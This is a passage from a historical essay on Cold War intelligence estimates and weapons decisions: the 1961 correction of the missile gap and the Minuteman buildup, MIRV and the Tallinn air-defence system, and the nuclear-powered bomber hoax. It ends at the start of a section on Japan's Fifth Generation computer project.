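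On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights stopped. The first usable satellite photographs arrived that August from Corona, a programme that returned its film to earth in a capsule. Satellite photographs showed less detail than those from a U-2 but covered far more ground. In December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and from June 1961 the pictures were sharp enough to follow construction.

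The photographs let analysts count launch sites in a way they could not before. Sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and many previously suspected sites turned out to contain nothing. When a photograph of a likely area showed no launch sites, analysts now had evidence against deployment there, which they had lacked before the area was photographed.

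Other sources helped explain the satellite images. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's ICBM programme was mostly bluff. Analysts also pieced together that a new type of missile had exploded at the test range the previous October, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The new missile was evidently being developed to replace the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6.

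The SS-6 flew well but made a poor weapon. It was very large, needed elaborate support facilities and used supercold fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. Analysts had been roughly right about the SS-6 and the industry behind it, but had wrongly assumed that a state able to deploy a working weapon in quantity would do so. British intelligence forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately from very similar raw evidence, so the assumptions seem to have mattered at least as much as the shortage of photographs.

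The correction left the estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles unchanged, because the same evidence supported it. These missiles could reach Europe and parts of Asia but not the United States. The agencies put them at 250 to 300 launchers, and British analysts estimated them poorly.

### Ellsberg's four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who advised the Pentagon, later wrote that a 1961 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) had found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk. Belfield links the figure to the June 1961 estimate, but the majority estimate that month was 50 to 100 launchers. The big reduction came on 21 September, when NIE 11-8/1-61 gave a range of 10 to 25 (State Department Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

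The range was the agencies' agreed judgement at the time, and it had to include launchers they might have overlooked. At the low end, they assumed that the Soviet Union could fire a token salvo from a few launchers at the test range and one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk. At the high end, they allowed for a few more complexes that the satellites had missed. The figure of four missiles is instead close to the number they had located in the field, and it matches the later count that Parkinson and Potter give for mid-1961.

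Ellsberg's comparison with American forces holds whether the Soviet Union had four ICBMs or 25. He recalled about forty operational American ICBMs, and McNamara's figures for mid-1961 show 42, made up of 36 Atlas missiles and 6 Titans. That is about ten times the lower Soviet count and well above the higher one. The United States also had 80 Polaris missiles on submarines.

The new number led Ellsberg to doubt the premise that the Soviets sought world conquest as Hitler had. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years when they might have disarmed the United States, and it hadn't tried. The official estimate drew a weaker conclusion. It still judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable, and it projected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The later count for that date was 91, so this forecast was right.

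### How the news came out

McNamara told reporters at a background briefing on 6 February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and they published what he said. Kennedy had just won an election in which the gap was an issue, and the White House responded that the administration had reached no such conclusion.

McNamara reached the corrected view from his own reading of the evidence about seven months before it became the agreed national estimate. At the time, the CIA still forecast that the Soviet Union would have 150 launchers by the middle of the year. The agency warned in its May briefing notes that a review might lead to some revision, and the June estimate lowered the number to 50 to 100. In a memorandum written before the September revision and later published by the Office of the Historian, officials called even that range "probably too high".

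The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, reported the new estimate in the Washington Post four days after the agencies approved it. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said officially that after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and that the Soviet Union responded with nuclear tests, including the largest ever, on 30 October. The speech may well have embarrassed Khrushchev, but it can't have caused the largest test, because he had already announced it on 17 October.

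The timing makes this an unusually good case for studying what a correction changes. Kennedy and McNamara had the new estimate in September, the public knew its main findings by October, and the budget that would decide the next stage of the missile programme wasn't due in Congress until January 1962.

### From 600 Minutemen to 1,000

Eisenhower's last budget provided for 540 Minuteman missiles, 90 of them on trains. In March 1961, after McNamara concluded that the United States was ahead, Kennedy raised the number to 600, all in fixed silos. He also doubled the planned capacity of the production line and sped up the building of Polaris submarines.

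McNamara's memorandum on the next budget reached the White House shortly after 23 September. He recommended 100 more fixed Minutemen for that year and a force of 900 by mid-1967, rising to 1,100 by mid-1969, with another 100 on trains. The Air Force wanted 2,300 fixed missiles by 1967 and 300 mobile ones. According to Hartung, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command proposed up to 10,000.

In the memorandum, McNamara credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 operational launchers, about twice the range in the new estimate, which the agencies had approved two days earlier. He forecast 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964, but also tested his programme against the Air Force's June forecast of about 850 for that date. His table showed the United States with 849 by then: 600 Minutemen, 135 Atlases and 114 Titans. All 600 Minutemen were already on order, so even the highest forecast in circulation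 gave no reason to buy more missiles for 1964. By September the Air Force itself had cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 550 to about 250.

Officials in the White House and the Budget Bureau reviewed the force McNamara proposed. Their comments are in a paper catalogued as *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), though General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, probably didn't write it, since it refers to him in the third person. McNamara's analysis had convinced all the reviewers that the country didn't need a larger force than he proposed. Most thought it also showed that a smaller one would do, "particularly when the more recent intelligence estimates are taken into account". They asked, for example, whether deterrence required 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities, when the 29 already approved could threaten about 150.

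The planned Minuteman force continued to grow, though by less than the Air Force wanted. McNamara's 1961 plan, proposed when the corrected estimate arrived, called for 800 fixed and 100 mobile missiles by mid-1966. He later dropped the mobile missiles. In October 1962, as the first Minutemen entered service during the Cuban missile crisis, Air Force Secretary Zuckert (1962) reported to Kennedy a "present goal of 800". The following year's budget provided for 950 by mid-1966, so two years after the correction the approved force was slightly larger than the 900 McNamara had proposed.

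In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the budget director, advised the new president, Lyndon Johnson, not to go beyond the 950 missiles. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* argued that McNamara's own latest analysis made the need for more "questionable". The changes Gordon proposed would have saved $571 million in new budget authority for 1965. Johnson's administration settled on 1,000 missiles. In November 1965 a draft Pentagon memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1965), called that figure the "previously approved level" and recommended keeping it.

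### Why 1,000

The cost of finishing the Minuteman programme explains little of the buildup. In September 1961 the Air Force hadn't deployed any Minutemen, so most of the spending on the programme lay ahead. Decisions made in previous years did account for $6.9 billion of the $8.9 billion that McNamara requested for strategic forces in the 1963 fiscal year. But the 400 Minutemen that raised the total from the 600 on order to the final 1,000 were new purchases. McNamara put the cost of a fixed missile at about $5.5 million, including five years of operation, so those 400 came to roughly $2.2 billion.

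The remaining Soviet threat explains more of the buildup. McNamara wanted enough weapons to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, with a protected reserve to threaten cities. He thought this would deter attacks on allies better than a small force aimed only at cities. The size of the force he wanted depended on the number of Soviet targets, and he hedged heavily on that number. For 1967 he assumed 400 to 1,100 Soviet missiles in hardened sites, which can survive all but a very close explosion. He acknowledged having no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any sites.

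His calculations supported the Air Force more than he admitted. He argued that spending an extra $10 billion or so over five years on the services' larger forces "yields very little in terms of target destruction." That was true for cities. In his middle case for 1967, his force and the services' forces would each destroy 79 percent of urban industry. But the services' forces would destroy 25 percent of hardened missile sites instead of 7 percent, and 97 percent of unprotected ones instead of 82 percent. A general who cared most about destroying Soviet missiles before they could be fired had some reason to want the larger forces, although they would still leave three-quarters of the hardened sites intact, if those sites existed.

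In his September 1967 speech, McNamara explained the buildup as insurance. He said the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961 but could build many more, and the United States couldn't be sure that it wouldn't. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. He maintained that the decision had been justified when he made it, and that it must have influenced what the Soviets did next.

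The satellite photographs had left Soviet intentions uncertain, but in 1961 McNamara had described to Kennedy a cheaper form of insurance than extra missiles. He was confident that the United States would notice an unexpectedly large Soviet buildup in time to respond. As a hedge, he was expanding the Minuteman production line to more than 60 missiles a month, and a new missile would take about 26 months from order to deployment. The September estimate can be used to check whether that was fast enough. It projected that the Soviet Union might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and that US intelligence would detect the construction. If the Soviet Union had 400 launchers by mid-1964, the top of McNamara's range, and then added 150 a year, it would have had about 725 after 26 months, fewer than the some 850 missiles the United States already had on the way. Spare production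 capacity would therefore have covered the danger as McNamara then understood it, without the extra missiles.

A planner who feared in 1961 that the Soviets would build more than 150 launchers a year, as they did at times in the later 1960s, might have wanted a larger margin. The officials who reviewed the programme that November knew of these uncertainties, but most still thought it too large on "purely military grounds".

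The remaining explanation is politics. The reviewers warned Kennedy that even McNamara's programme might look too small to a public that expected "ever-increasing strategic missile forces and airpower". The administration would have to tell Congress, for the first time, that the country was close to having enough. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and several of the senators who would judge his budget had spent years accusing Eisenhower of complacency. The journalist David Halberstam writes that McNamara admitted to Kennedy that a smaller force would be enough, but defended 950 missiles as the fewest he could take to Congress without being "murdered". The story is secondhand but consistent with the memorandum of November 1961.

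Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, the fullest study of the decision, attributes the size of the force to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress as well as to strategic analysis. The declassified papers support him, since the successive Minuteman goals of 800, 950 and 1,000 don't track changes in forecasts of Soviet forces. In October 1963 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The United States was then planning nearly three times the upper figure in Minutemen alone.

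Air Force demands probably also pulled the number up indirectly. A figure near 1,000 looked moderate when one side wanted 2,300 missiles and the other preferred about 600. McNamara could truthfully tell the White House that he had held the generals back. The services' full programme would have given the United States 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, compared with 1,887 under his.

The reason for the buildup had also changed. Kennedy took office promising to catch up with the Soviet Union, but by September 1961 McNamara was offering him "substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack, if the most likely forecasts proved correct. Once officials had accepted superiority as the goal, learning that they already had it gave them no reason to stop.

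The first 600 Minutemen were a defensible hedge against a rival that could build quickly and often boasted, so they don't look like momentum as defined earlier. The last few hundred come much closer, because the White House's own reviewers couldn't justify them by the remaining threat, and they weren't a cheap final step in a nearly finished programme.

The mistaken forecasts mainly affected how many ICBMs the United States built and how quickly, not whether it built them. Eisenhower had made ICBM development a top national priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet test. Belfield thinks the fear of a gap brought American ICBMs forward by perhaps five years.

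### When the forecasts ran too low

The Soviet Union eventually built the large force that Americans had feared. According to an intelligence estimate reproduced by The Black Vault, it had 1,527 ICBM launchers on 1 October 1972. That is an average increase of about 155 a year since mid-1963. The United States kept its 1,000 Minutemen and 54 Titans, and improved them by fitting missiles with several warheads each.

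The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American projections in the 1960s failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at RAND, used such underestimates to argue against the idea that American exaggeration had driven an arms race. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had presented to Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most had been too low. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling for years. McNamara had planned for this in 1961, projecting that annual funding would drop from $9.3 billion to $4.1 billion over five years.

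Wohlstetter's evidence of low forecasts is a serious objection to the view that intelligence agencies always inflate threats. The agencies probably forecast low partly because earlier high forecasts had badly embarrassed them. The evidence is weaker as a defence of the Minuteman decision, because most of that decision was made before the low forecasts. Officials in 1961 and 1963 bought more missiles than their forecasts seemed to require, and those forecasts later proved too low for reasons nobody had foreseen.

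The Soviet buildup would vindicate the decision more clearly if the decision had not influenced it. The evidence is mixed. The agencies believed in September 1961 that the Soviet Union already wanted several hundred ICBMs, and Penkovsky warned that it would have many in time. But "several hundred" is far fewer than 1,527, and if Soviet leaders were trying to match or exceed the American force, its size helped set their target. Kennedy's reviewers raised this possibility in November 1961 but thought it too difficult to analyse with any confidence. They suggested that the budget presentation stress the slowing rate of the American buildup.

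Criticism like Wohlstetter's affected the estimates themselves. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let outside experts examine the same intelligence as the agencies and write a competing assessment. The group that studied Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It argued that the agencies had counted weapons but neglected Soviet intentions, and that the country was seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war.

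Several of Team B's estimates proved too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The team also found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines without sound, and took this as a sign that the Soviets might have hidden a successful one. The Air Force had reasoned similarly in 1960 about launch sites it had not found, but its reasoning was more excusable because nobody had yet photographed most of the Soviet Union.

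In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half the rate it had previously reported, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The United States was several years into its own large buildup, and its defence budget continued to rise until 1985. The new figures were a weaker reason to stop than the satellite photographs had been in 1961, because slower growth in spending did not reduce the large force the Soviet Union had already built.

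## Multiple warheads and the nuclear-powered bomber

Satellite photographs let American analysts count Soviet missile launchers from 1961, which ended the belief in a missile gap, but the photographs couldn't always show what a new missile was for. In 1964 a satellite photographed an unfamiliar type of launch site in the western Soviet Union. Some analysts thought its missiles were meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they were meant to shoot down aircraft. The United States developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States deployed the first MIRVs in 1970, about three years after the CIA had concluded that the new sites were only for air defence.

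The United States was also developing a nuclear-powered bomber when, in December 1958, a trade magazine falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, after about fifteen years and $1 billion, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

### One missile, several warheads

A single-warhead missile burns its rockets for a few minutes, then releases the warhead, which coasts to its target. A MIRVed missile has a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, on top of its main rockets. When those burn out, the bus turns, adjusts its speed and releases one warhead, then repeats the process for the next. Over a flight of thousands of kilometres, slight differences in speed at release spread the warheads far enough apart that they can land on separate cities or bases.

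The warheads on a MIRV missile can also all go to the same target, which is how MIRV was meant to defeat defences. *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel's history of American intelligence on the new Soviet sites, calls this method exhaustion. If Moscow has 100 interceptors and each can destroy one warhead, an attacker who sends 150 warheads will get at least 50 through, even if every interceptor works. That takes 150 missiles with one warhead each, or 50 missiles with three. Decoys and radar jamming might have been cheaper, but they could fail if Soviet radars were better than the Americans thought.

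Before 1964 many people in the military disliked MIRV because they saw it as a way to save money. A country that wanted 200 warheads could put ten on each missile and buy only 20 missiles, which an enemy could destroy much more easily than 200. The prospect of a large Soviet defence gave the United States a reason to keep all 200 missiles and put 2,000 warheads on them.

*Making the MIRV* (Greenwood, 1975), a study of the decision to develop MIRVs, began as a thesis on "qualitative improvements" in strategic arms. The distinction between better missiles and more missiles mattered because McNamara was holding the Minuteman force at about 1,000. With MIRVs, the Air Force could cover more Soviet targets without asking for more launchers.

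### What the satellite found near Tallinn

American analysts already expected a Soviet missile defence. In April 1960 a U-2 plane had photographed two large radars at the Sary Shagan test centre. A nuclear explosion nearby in October 1961 happened to reflect radio signals to American listening posts, which confirmed that the radars tracked ballistic missiles.

Film that a Corona satellite returned in July 1964 showed two launch sites laid out in a new pattern. One was near Tallinn, the capital of Soviet Estonia, and the other near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each, but it held no missiles or electronic equipment. Analysts called the weapon the Tallinn system but couldn't tell whether it was meant to shoot down aircraft or missiles.

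Neither town was near anything that seemed a priority to defend, so analysts inferred that the system protected a wide area. Both towns lay under the routes that American bombers and ICBMs would take to the main Soviet targets. In their December 1964 estimate, from which none dissented, the agencies saw "persuasive reasons" for linking the sites to missile defence but called any firm judgement premature.

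The United States had already decided in November to deploy MIRV. Manteuffel attributes the decision mainly to the new Soviet construction. The United States also had evidence of a Soviet missile defence besides the Tallinn sites. On 7 November the Soviet Union had paraded a missile that its announcer described as a ballistic missile interceptor, and it was building large new launch sites around Moscow. The Moscow system was a real missile defence, and Helms (1966), in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, reported that all the agencies agreed it was.

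Moscow's antimissile system was too small to require MIRVs. The Soviet Union planned 128 interceptors there and built 64, while by 1966 the United States had more than 800 Minuteman and about 650 Polaris missiles. Even a hawkish Senate subcommittee accepted in a 1968 report that the United States could defeat the system without MIRVs.

The Tallinn system eventually had more than 100 sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 launchers in all. The United States had about 1,700 ICBMs and Polaris missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union couldn't have used every launcher against one attack, because an interceptor in Estonia can't defend a city in the Urals. Still, the numbers help explain why even a small chance that the system could stop missiles worried American planners.

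### How the agencies changed their minds

In August 1965 a CIA photographic unit listed the Tallinn system as a probable long-range air defence, without explaining why. By November the CIA thought the system had little or no ability to stop ballistic missiles. Its radars turned mechanically, like those of older Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and CIA analysts believed a missile defence needed radars that steered their beams electronically. The Soviet Union was building such radars around Moscow, but many Tallinn sites were out of their range. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Army and the Air Force disagreed, arguing that the sites' own radars might be good enough to defend a small area.

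A misread photograph then strengthened their case. In February 1966 CIA analysts saw what seemed to be the Tallinn missile, with a cluster of boosters and no wings. This suggested the missile was much faster than it needed to be to catch an aircraft. In August 1967 the analysts reported that a shadow had confused them and that the missile did have wings, which are useful only inside the atmosphere. No one had seen a place to store nuclear warheads at a Tallinn site either, and most analysts thought an interceptor would need a nuclear warhead because it wasn't accurate enough to destroy an incoming warhead with conventional explosives.

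The table sets the agencies' judgements beside the progress of MIRV, as Manteuffel reports both.

| Date | CIA view or main text of the estimate | Dissents | MIRV programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1964 | Too early to judge | None | Decision to deploy |
| November 1965 | Little or no use against missiles | DIA, Army, Air Force: more likely a missile defence | In development |
| 1967 | Only for aircraft and cruise missiles | DIA: missile defence unlikely but possible; Army: possible at some sites; Air Force: a missile defence covering wide areas | In development |
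| 1968 | Air defence | Army, Air Force: some sites may also defend against ICBMs | First flight tests in August |
| 1971 | Air defence | None | Minuteman III in service since 1970; Poseidon enters service |

A CIA officer who reviewed the 1967 dissents noticed that they matched the services' interests. The Army would run any American missile defence, and a Soviet defence made it easier for the Army to ask for one. The Air Force wanted the Minuteman III, the version with MIRVs. The officer also saw a better motive for the Air Force's dissent, since it had to make sure its missiles reached their targets and had more reason than anyone to worry about a defence.

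The Army and Air Force had one argument that didn't depend on radars or wings. In 1968 they asked why the Soviet Union would spend so much on air defence when missiles had become the greater danger. Manteuffel answers that the Soviets may have started the system about ten years earlier to stop the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber. If so, the United States built MIRVs partly to defeat a defence against a bomber that it had cancelled before it entered service.

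The agencies did recognise by then that the Soviets were reacting to the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (31 October 1968), an intelligence estimate, attributed the Soviet effort in strategic defence primarily to the size and variety of American attack forces.

### Deployment, the 1972 treaty and Soviet MIRVs

The CIA reached its firm conclusion in August 1967, a year before the first MIRV flight test. Manteuffel thinks the 1968 estimate came too late to affect MIRV because flight tests had begun in August 1968, but a successful test doesn't oblige anyone to buy the weapon. The Minuteman III alone cost about $12 billion to acquire, when the yearly defence budget had recently been $51 billion. Most of that $12 billion was probably still unspent in August 1967.

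Continuing to develop MIRV was a reasonable hedge. Satellites might not have revealed a change to the Tallinn system's electronics, and as late as the mid-1970s the United States had no recording of the system's radar signals during an engagement. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that he found it "difficult to accept" that the system was only for air defence. His doubt was a good reason to have MIRVs ready, but a weaker one for installing them on hundreds of missiles before anyone had seen signs of an upgrade.

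*Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a top-secret memorandum of 1969, argued that the United States had little need for intelligence on Soviet missile defences, because it had already built or programmed enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger system than the agencies expected. The memorandum made an exception for intelligence on an upgrade of the Tallinn system. Its argument suggests that by 1969 a lower estimate of Soviet defences would have changed very little. It doesn't show that the United States could have done without MIRVs, because the programmed weapons presumably included them.

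In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also prohibited giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, which people had feared the Tallinn system could do.

The treaty weakened the original case for MIRV, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles had carried only one warhead, and a Soviet first strike had destroyed four-fifths of them, about 331 would have survived. Even if 200 Soviet interceptors had then worked perfectly and all defended the right targets, about 131 warheads would have got through. A planner who expected heavier losses or Soviet cheating might have wanted more warheads.

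The Air Force nevertheless continued installing MIRVs, and by 1975 it had replaced 550 of its 1,000 Minutemen with Minuteman IIIs. It could also use the extra warheads against the Soviet Union's ICBM launchers, which by then numbered about 1,500. An agreement signed alongside the treaty had frozen the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, so MIRV was the obvious way to enlarge a force.

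The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. Its largest missiles could carry as many as ten warheads. With two warheads aimed at each silo, one such missile could, if all went well, destroy five American Minuteman IIIs carrying 15 warheads in total. MIRVs therefore made striking first more attractive. The Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* counts the American and Soviet choices among the "missteps" that China, India and Pakistan should avoid.

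The American deployment of MIRVs is plausibly a case of what Glaser calls suboptimal arming, even though the Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs without the American example. The United States gained warheads it may not have needed and gave up a chance to negotiate a ban before either side had deployed MIRVs.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The Air Force began studying nuclear-powered aircraft in May 1946. A reactor uses so little fuel that a bomber might stay in the air for days and reach any target without refuelling. General Electric worked on an engine that heated air by passing it directly through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney tried to carry the heat from the reactor to the engine in liquid metal, which could have made the reactor smaller and lighter but required materials that had never been used in a reactor. Both designs also needed heavy shielding to protect the crew from radiation.

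The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the programme after it ended and put its cost at $1.04 billion. *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016) gives about $7 billion, perhaps in later dollars, but the GAO's total comes from a breakdown of the agencies' own costs.

Officials changed the programme's objectives repeatedly, and the GAO lists eight phases between 1952 and 1961. At different times the goal was a demonstration flight, a working bomber or research on reactors. In 1957 two Air Force review groups concluded that existing technology was not good enough to build the bomber the Air Force had asked for.

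In October 1957 a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear programmes for Congress, appealed to President Eisenhower for more support for the nuclear-powered bomber, citing the first Soviet satellite as a new reason. He refused an accelerated flight programme in February 1958 because he thought an early demonstration would take effort away from developing a useful military aircraft. That October the Air Force asked for $146.7 million, partly to prepare for flight tests. By 27 November the Defense Department had rejected the tests and cut the amount to $75 million.

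### The story in Aviation Week

On 1 December 1958, Aviation Week published an article headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". It described a bomber with two nuclear engines, each producing 70,000 pounds of thrust, and two ordinary jets at the wing tips. The bomber might need another 18 months to two years to become fully operational, according to a newspaper report of 2 December in the Papers Past archive. Aviation Week also reported that a "wide variety of foreign observers" had seen the aircraft flying over Moscow, according to Time's *Slow Bird*.

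The aircraft was evidently the Myasishchev M-50, a supersonic bomber with ordinary jet engines. The Federation of American Scientists' *M-50 / M-52, Myasishchev 'Bounder'* dates its first flight to 27 October 1959, almost eleven months after the article. Someone had seen it on a Moscow factory airfield in August 1958, and a secret American intelligence bulletin reported the sighting that September. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* suggests the magazine may have drawn on this bulletin or on a General Electric briefing in November.

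Garthoff believes that most of the article was invented to win support for the American programme. Aviation Week's *1958*, a later account by the magazine, calls the story "an elaborate hoax" but leaves open who was responsible. The timing fits Garthoff's explanation. The magazine probably needed more than four days to prepare such a detailed article, but the argument over flight tests had been going on for much longer.

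The Soviet Union did have a nuclear aircraft programme. In the summer of 1961 it flew a modified Tu-95 bomber carrying a reactor that didn't power the aircraft. The United States had already flown a reactor as cargo 47 times between 1955 and 1957 to test shielding. According to a Russian account that Garthoff cites, Soviet intelligence learned of one of these flights, which spurred Soviet scientists on. By that account, the American programme encouraged the competition that its supporters later cited as a reason to fund it.

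Senator Dennis Chávez promised Eisenhower all the money he needed to fly an American nuclear aircraft, according to Ingenium. Air Force intelligence chief General Walsh, who had also dissented on Soviet missiles, wrote in a dissent to a December estimate that a Soviet nuclear propulsion system "could now be undergoing flight tests". No other agency joined him. The estimate's main text predicted only that the Soviet Union could fly a test aircraft within a few years.

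Eisenhower answered the story at a news conference on 10 December, saying there was "absolutely no intelligence, no reliable evidence of any kind" of a Soviet nuclear-powered flight. The magazine still referred to "the Soviet feat" in its issue of 22 December.

The Joint Committee continued to press for a flight date, and in February 1959 it said that spending $150 million a year on a holding operation was indefensible. But in July Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, ruled out a flight programme for the time being. He wrote that the programme was at least four years from flying an aircraft that "can just barely fly", and he moved the work back towards developing better reactors.

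Aviation Week's later account credits the story with helping to extend research funding for a few more years, but the available figures limit how large that effect could have been. York put spending at about $900 million by July 1959, and the final total was $1.04 billion, so roughly $140 million was spent in the last two years. Some of that would have been spent without the story, since the Defense Department had approved $75 million for the Air Force's part of the work before the story appeared.

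### The cancellation of March 1961

Eisenhower's final budget, sent to Congress in January 1961, cut funding for the nuclear-powered bomber programme by about half and called for work on only one engine. Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, proposed ending the programme. His reasons, as reproduced by the GAO, were that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion.

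Contractors employed more than 7,000 people on the programme. LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) reports that General Electric disputed both of Kennedy's reasons, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* describes "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. Some of the work continued for another purpose. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programmes, budgeted about $20 million in fiscal year 1962 for research on high-temperature materials and reactors.

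Kennedy ended the American programme before the intelligence agencies substantially corrected their estimate of the Soviet one, and he didn't mention a Soviet aircraft among his reasons. In June 1961 the agencies still judged that the Soviet Union could have flown a nuclear test aircraft in 1960, although they had no evidence that it had built one. In August they wrote that the Soviet effort might have met serious obstacles. They didn't suggest that the Soviets might have cancelled it until July 1963.

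### Why one survived and the other didn't

The money still to be spent doesn't explain the different outcomes, because the programme that continued had the larger remaining bill. The Minuteman III had most of its $12 billion ahead of it when the CIA reached its firm conclusion about the Tallinn system, while the nuclear aircraft needed at least another $1 billion to reach a first experimental flight. But the Minuteman III money paid for weapons that engineers could deliver within a few years, whereas the $1 billion would have paid for only a test flight, before any spending on a bomber fleet.

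The number of possible uses doesn't explain the outcomes either. The nuclear aircraft's supporters proposed it for bombing, launching missiles, reconnaissance, transport and hunting submarines, and the Joint Committee thought an early flight would raise confidence in American science. But other weapons could already do the military jobs. The deputy secretary of defense told Congress in 1959 that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over ordinary ones, and ICBMs were taking over the bomber's main task. MIRV had fewer uses, but it did something existing missiles couldn't.

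The Air Force, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission, large contractors and members of both parties in Congress backed the nuclear-powered aircraft, but the defence secretary's senior staff and eventually the president opposed it. From November 1964, the services and the Pentagon's civilian leaders both supported MIRV. President Johnson was approving budgets for MIRV in 1967 when he praised satellite intelligence for showing that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

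The Navy's behaviour is good evidence that the correction mattered little for MIRV. Its intelligence chief wrote in 1967 that the Tallinn system had negligible capabilities against ballistic missiles, yet the Navy still put MIRVs on its submarines in 1971. The Moscow defences gave the Navy some reason for this, but they were small and became subject to the ABM Treaty the following year.

Eisenhower's denial may have made it easier to resist Congress over the nuclear-powered aircraft in the winter of 1958, but it probably didn't decide the outcome. According to Time, the Pentagon was prepared to endure the propaganda even if the Soviet Union actually flew one first.

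## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge instead of only calculating. The project ran from 1982 to 1992. Many people in the United States and Europe feared that it would let Japan dominate the computer industry, and their governments and companies started research programmes partly in response. The main American programme was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that funds speculative technology. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

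Japan published its plans and invited Britain to take part, so foreigners knew roughly what it hoped to build, whereas American analysts of Soviet missiles had to guess at a secret programme. Foreigners disagreed about whether Japan could succeed.

### What Japan wanted to build

The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then small integrated circuits, and then chips with thousands of components. The fifth would also change how people wrote programs. Programmers ordinarily specify which steps the computer carries out and in what order, but in logic programming they write facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps needed to answer a question.

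A computer might store the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, along with a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked to name Ann's grandchildren, it searches for her children, finds Ben, then searches for his children and finds Carl. Each application of a rule counts, roughly, as one logical inference. A useful system might hold thousands of rules about diseases or engine faults, and the Japanese planners hoped that later systems would also understand speech and translate between languages.

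Searching through so many rules is slow, so the planners wanted many processors to work in parallel. If Ann has four children, four processors can search for her grandchildren at the same time, one for each child. Deciding what to do is harder when several rules might apply to the same problem. Ordinary logic programming tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. In KL1, the language the project developed for its parallel machines, each rule began with a test called a guard. The machine could check all the guards at once, but when it chose a rule that passed, it permanently dropped the others. This made the processors much easier to coordinate, but programmers had to do extra work whenever a problem required exploring every alternative.

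The project aimed for about 1,000 processors and 100 million to a billion inferences per second. Existing machines performed about 10,000 per second, according to a 1983 American estimate. Early reports abroad put the ten-year cost at around $850 million. The Japanese government eventually spent about ¥55 billion, or $300 million to $450 million depending on the exchange rate. Japanese computer companies also lent researchers to the project's central laboratory and built its machines.

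### The warning

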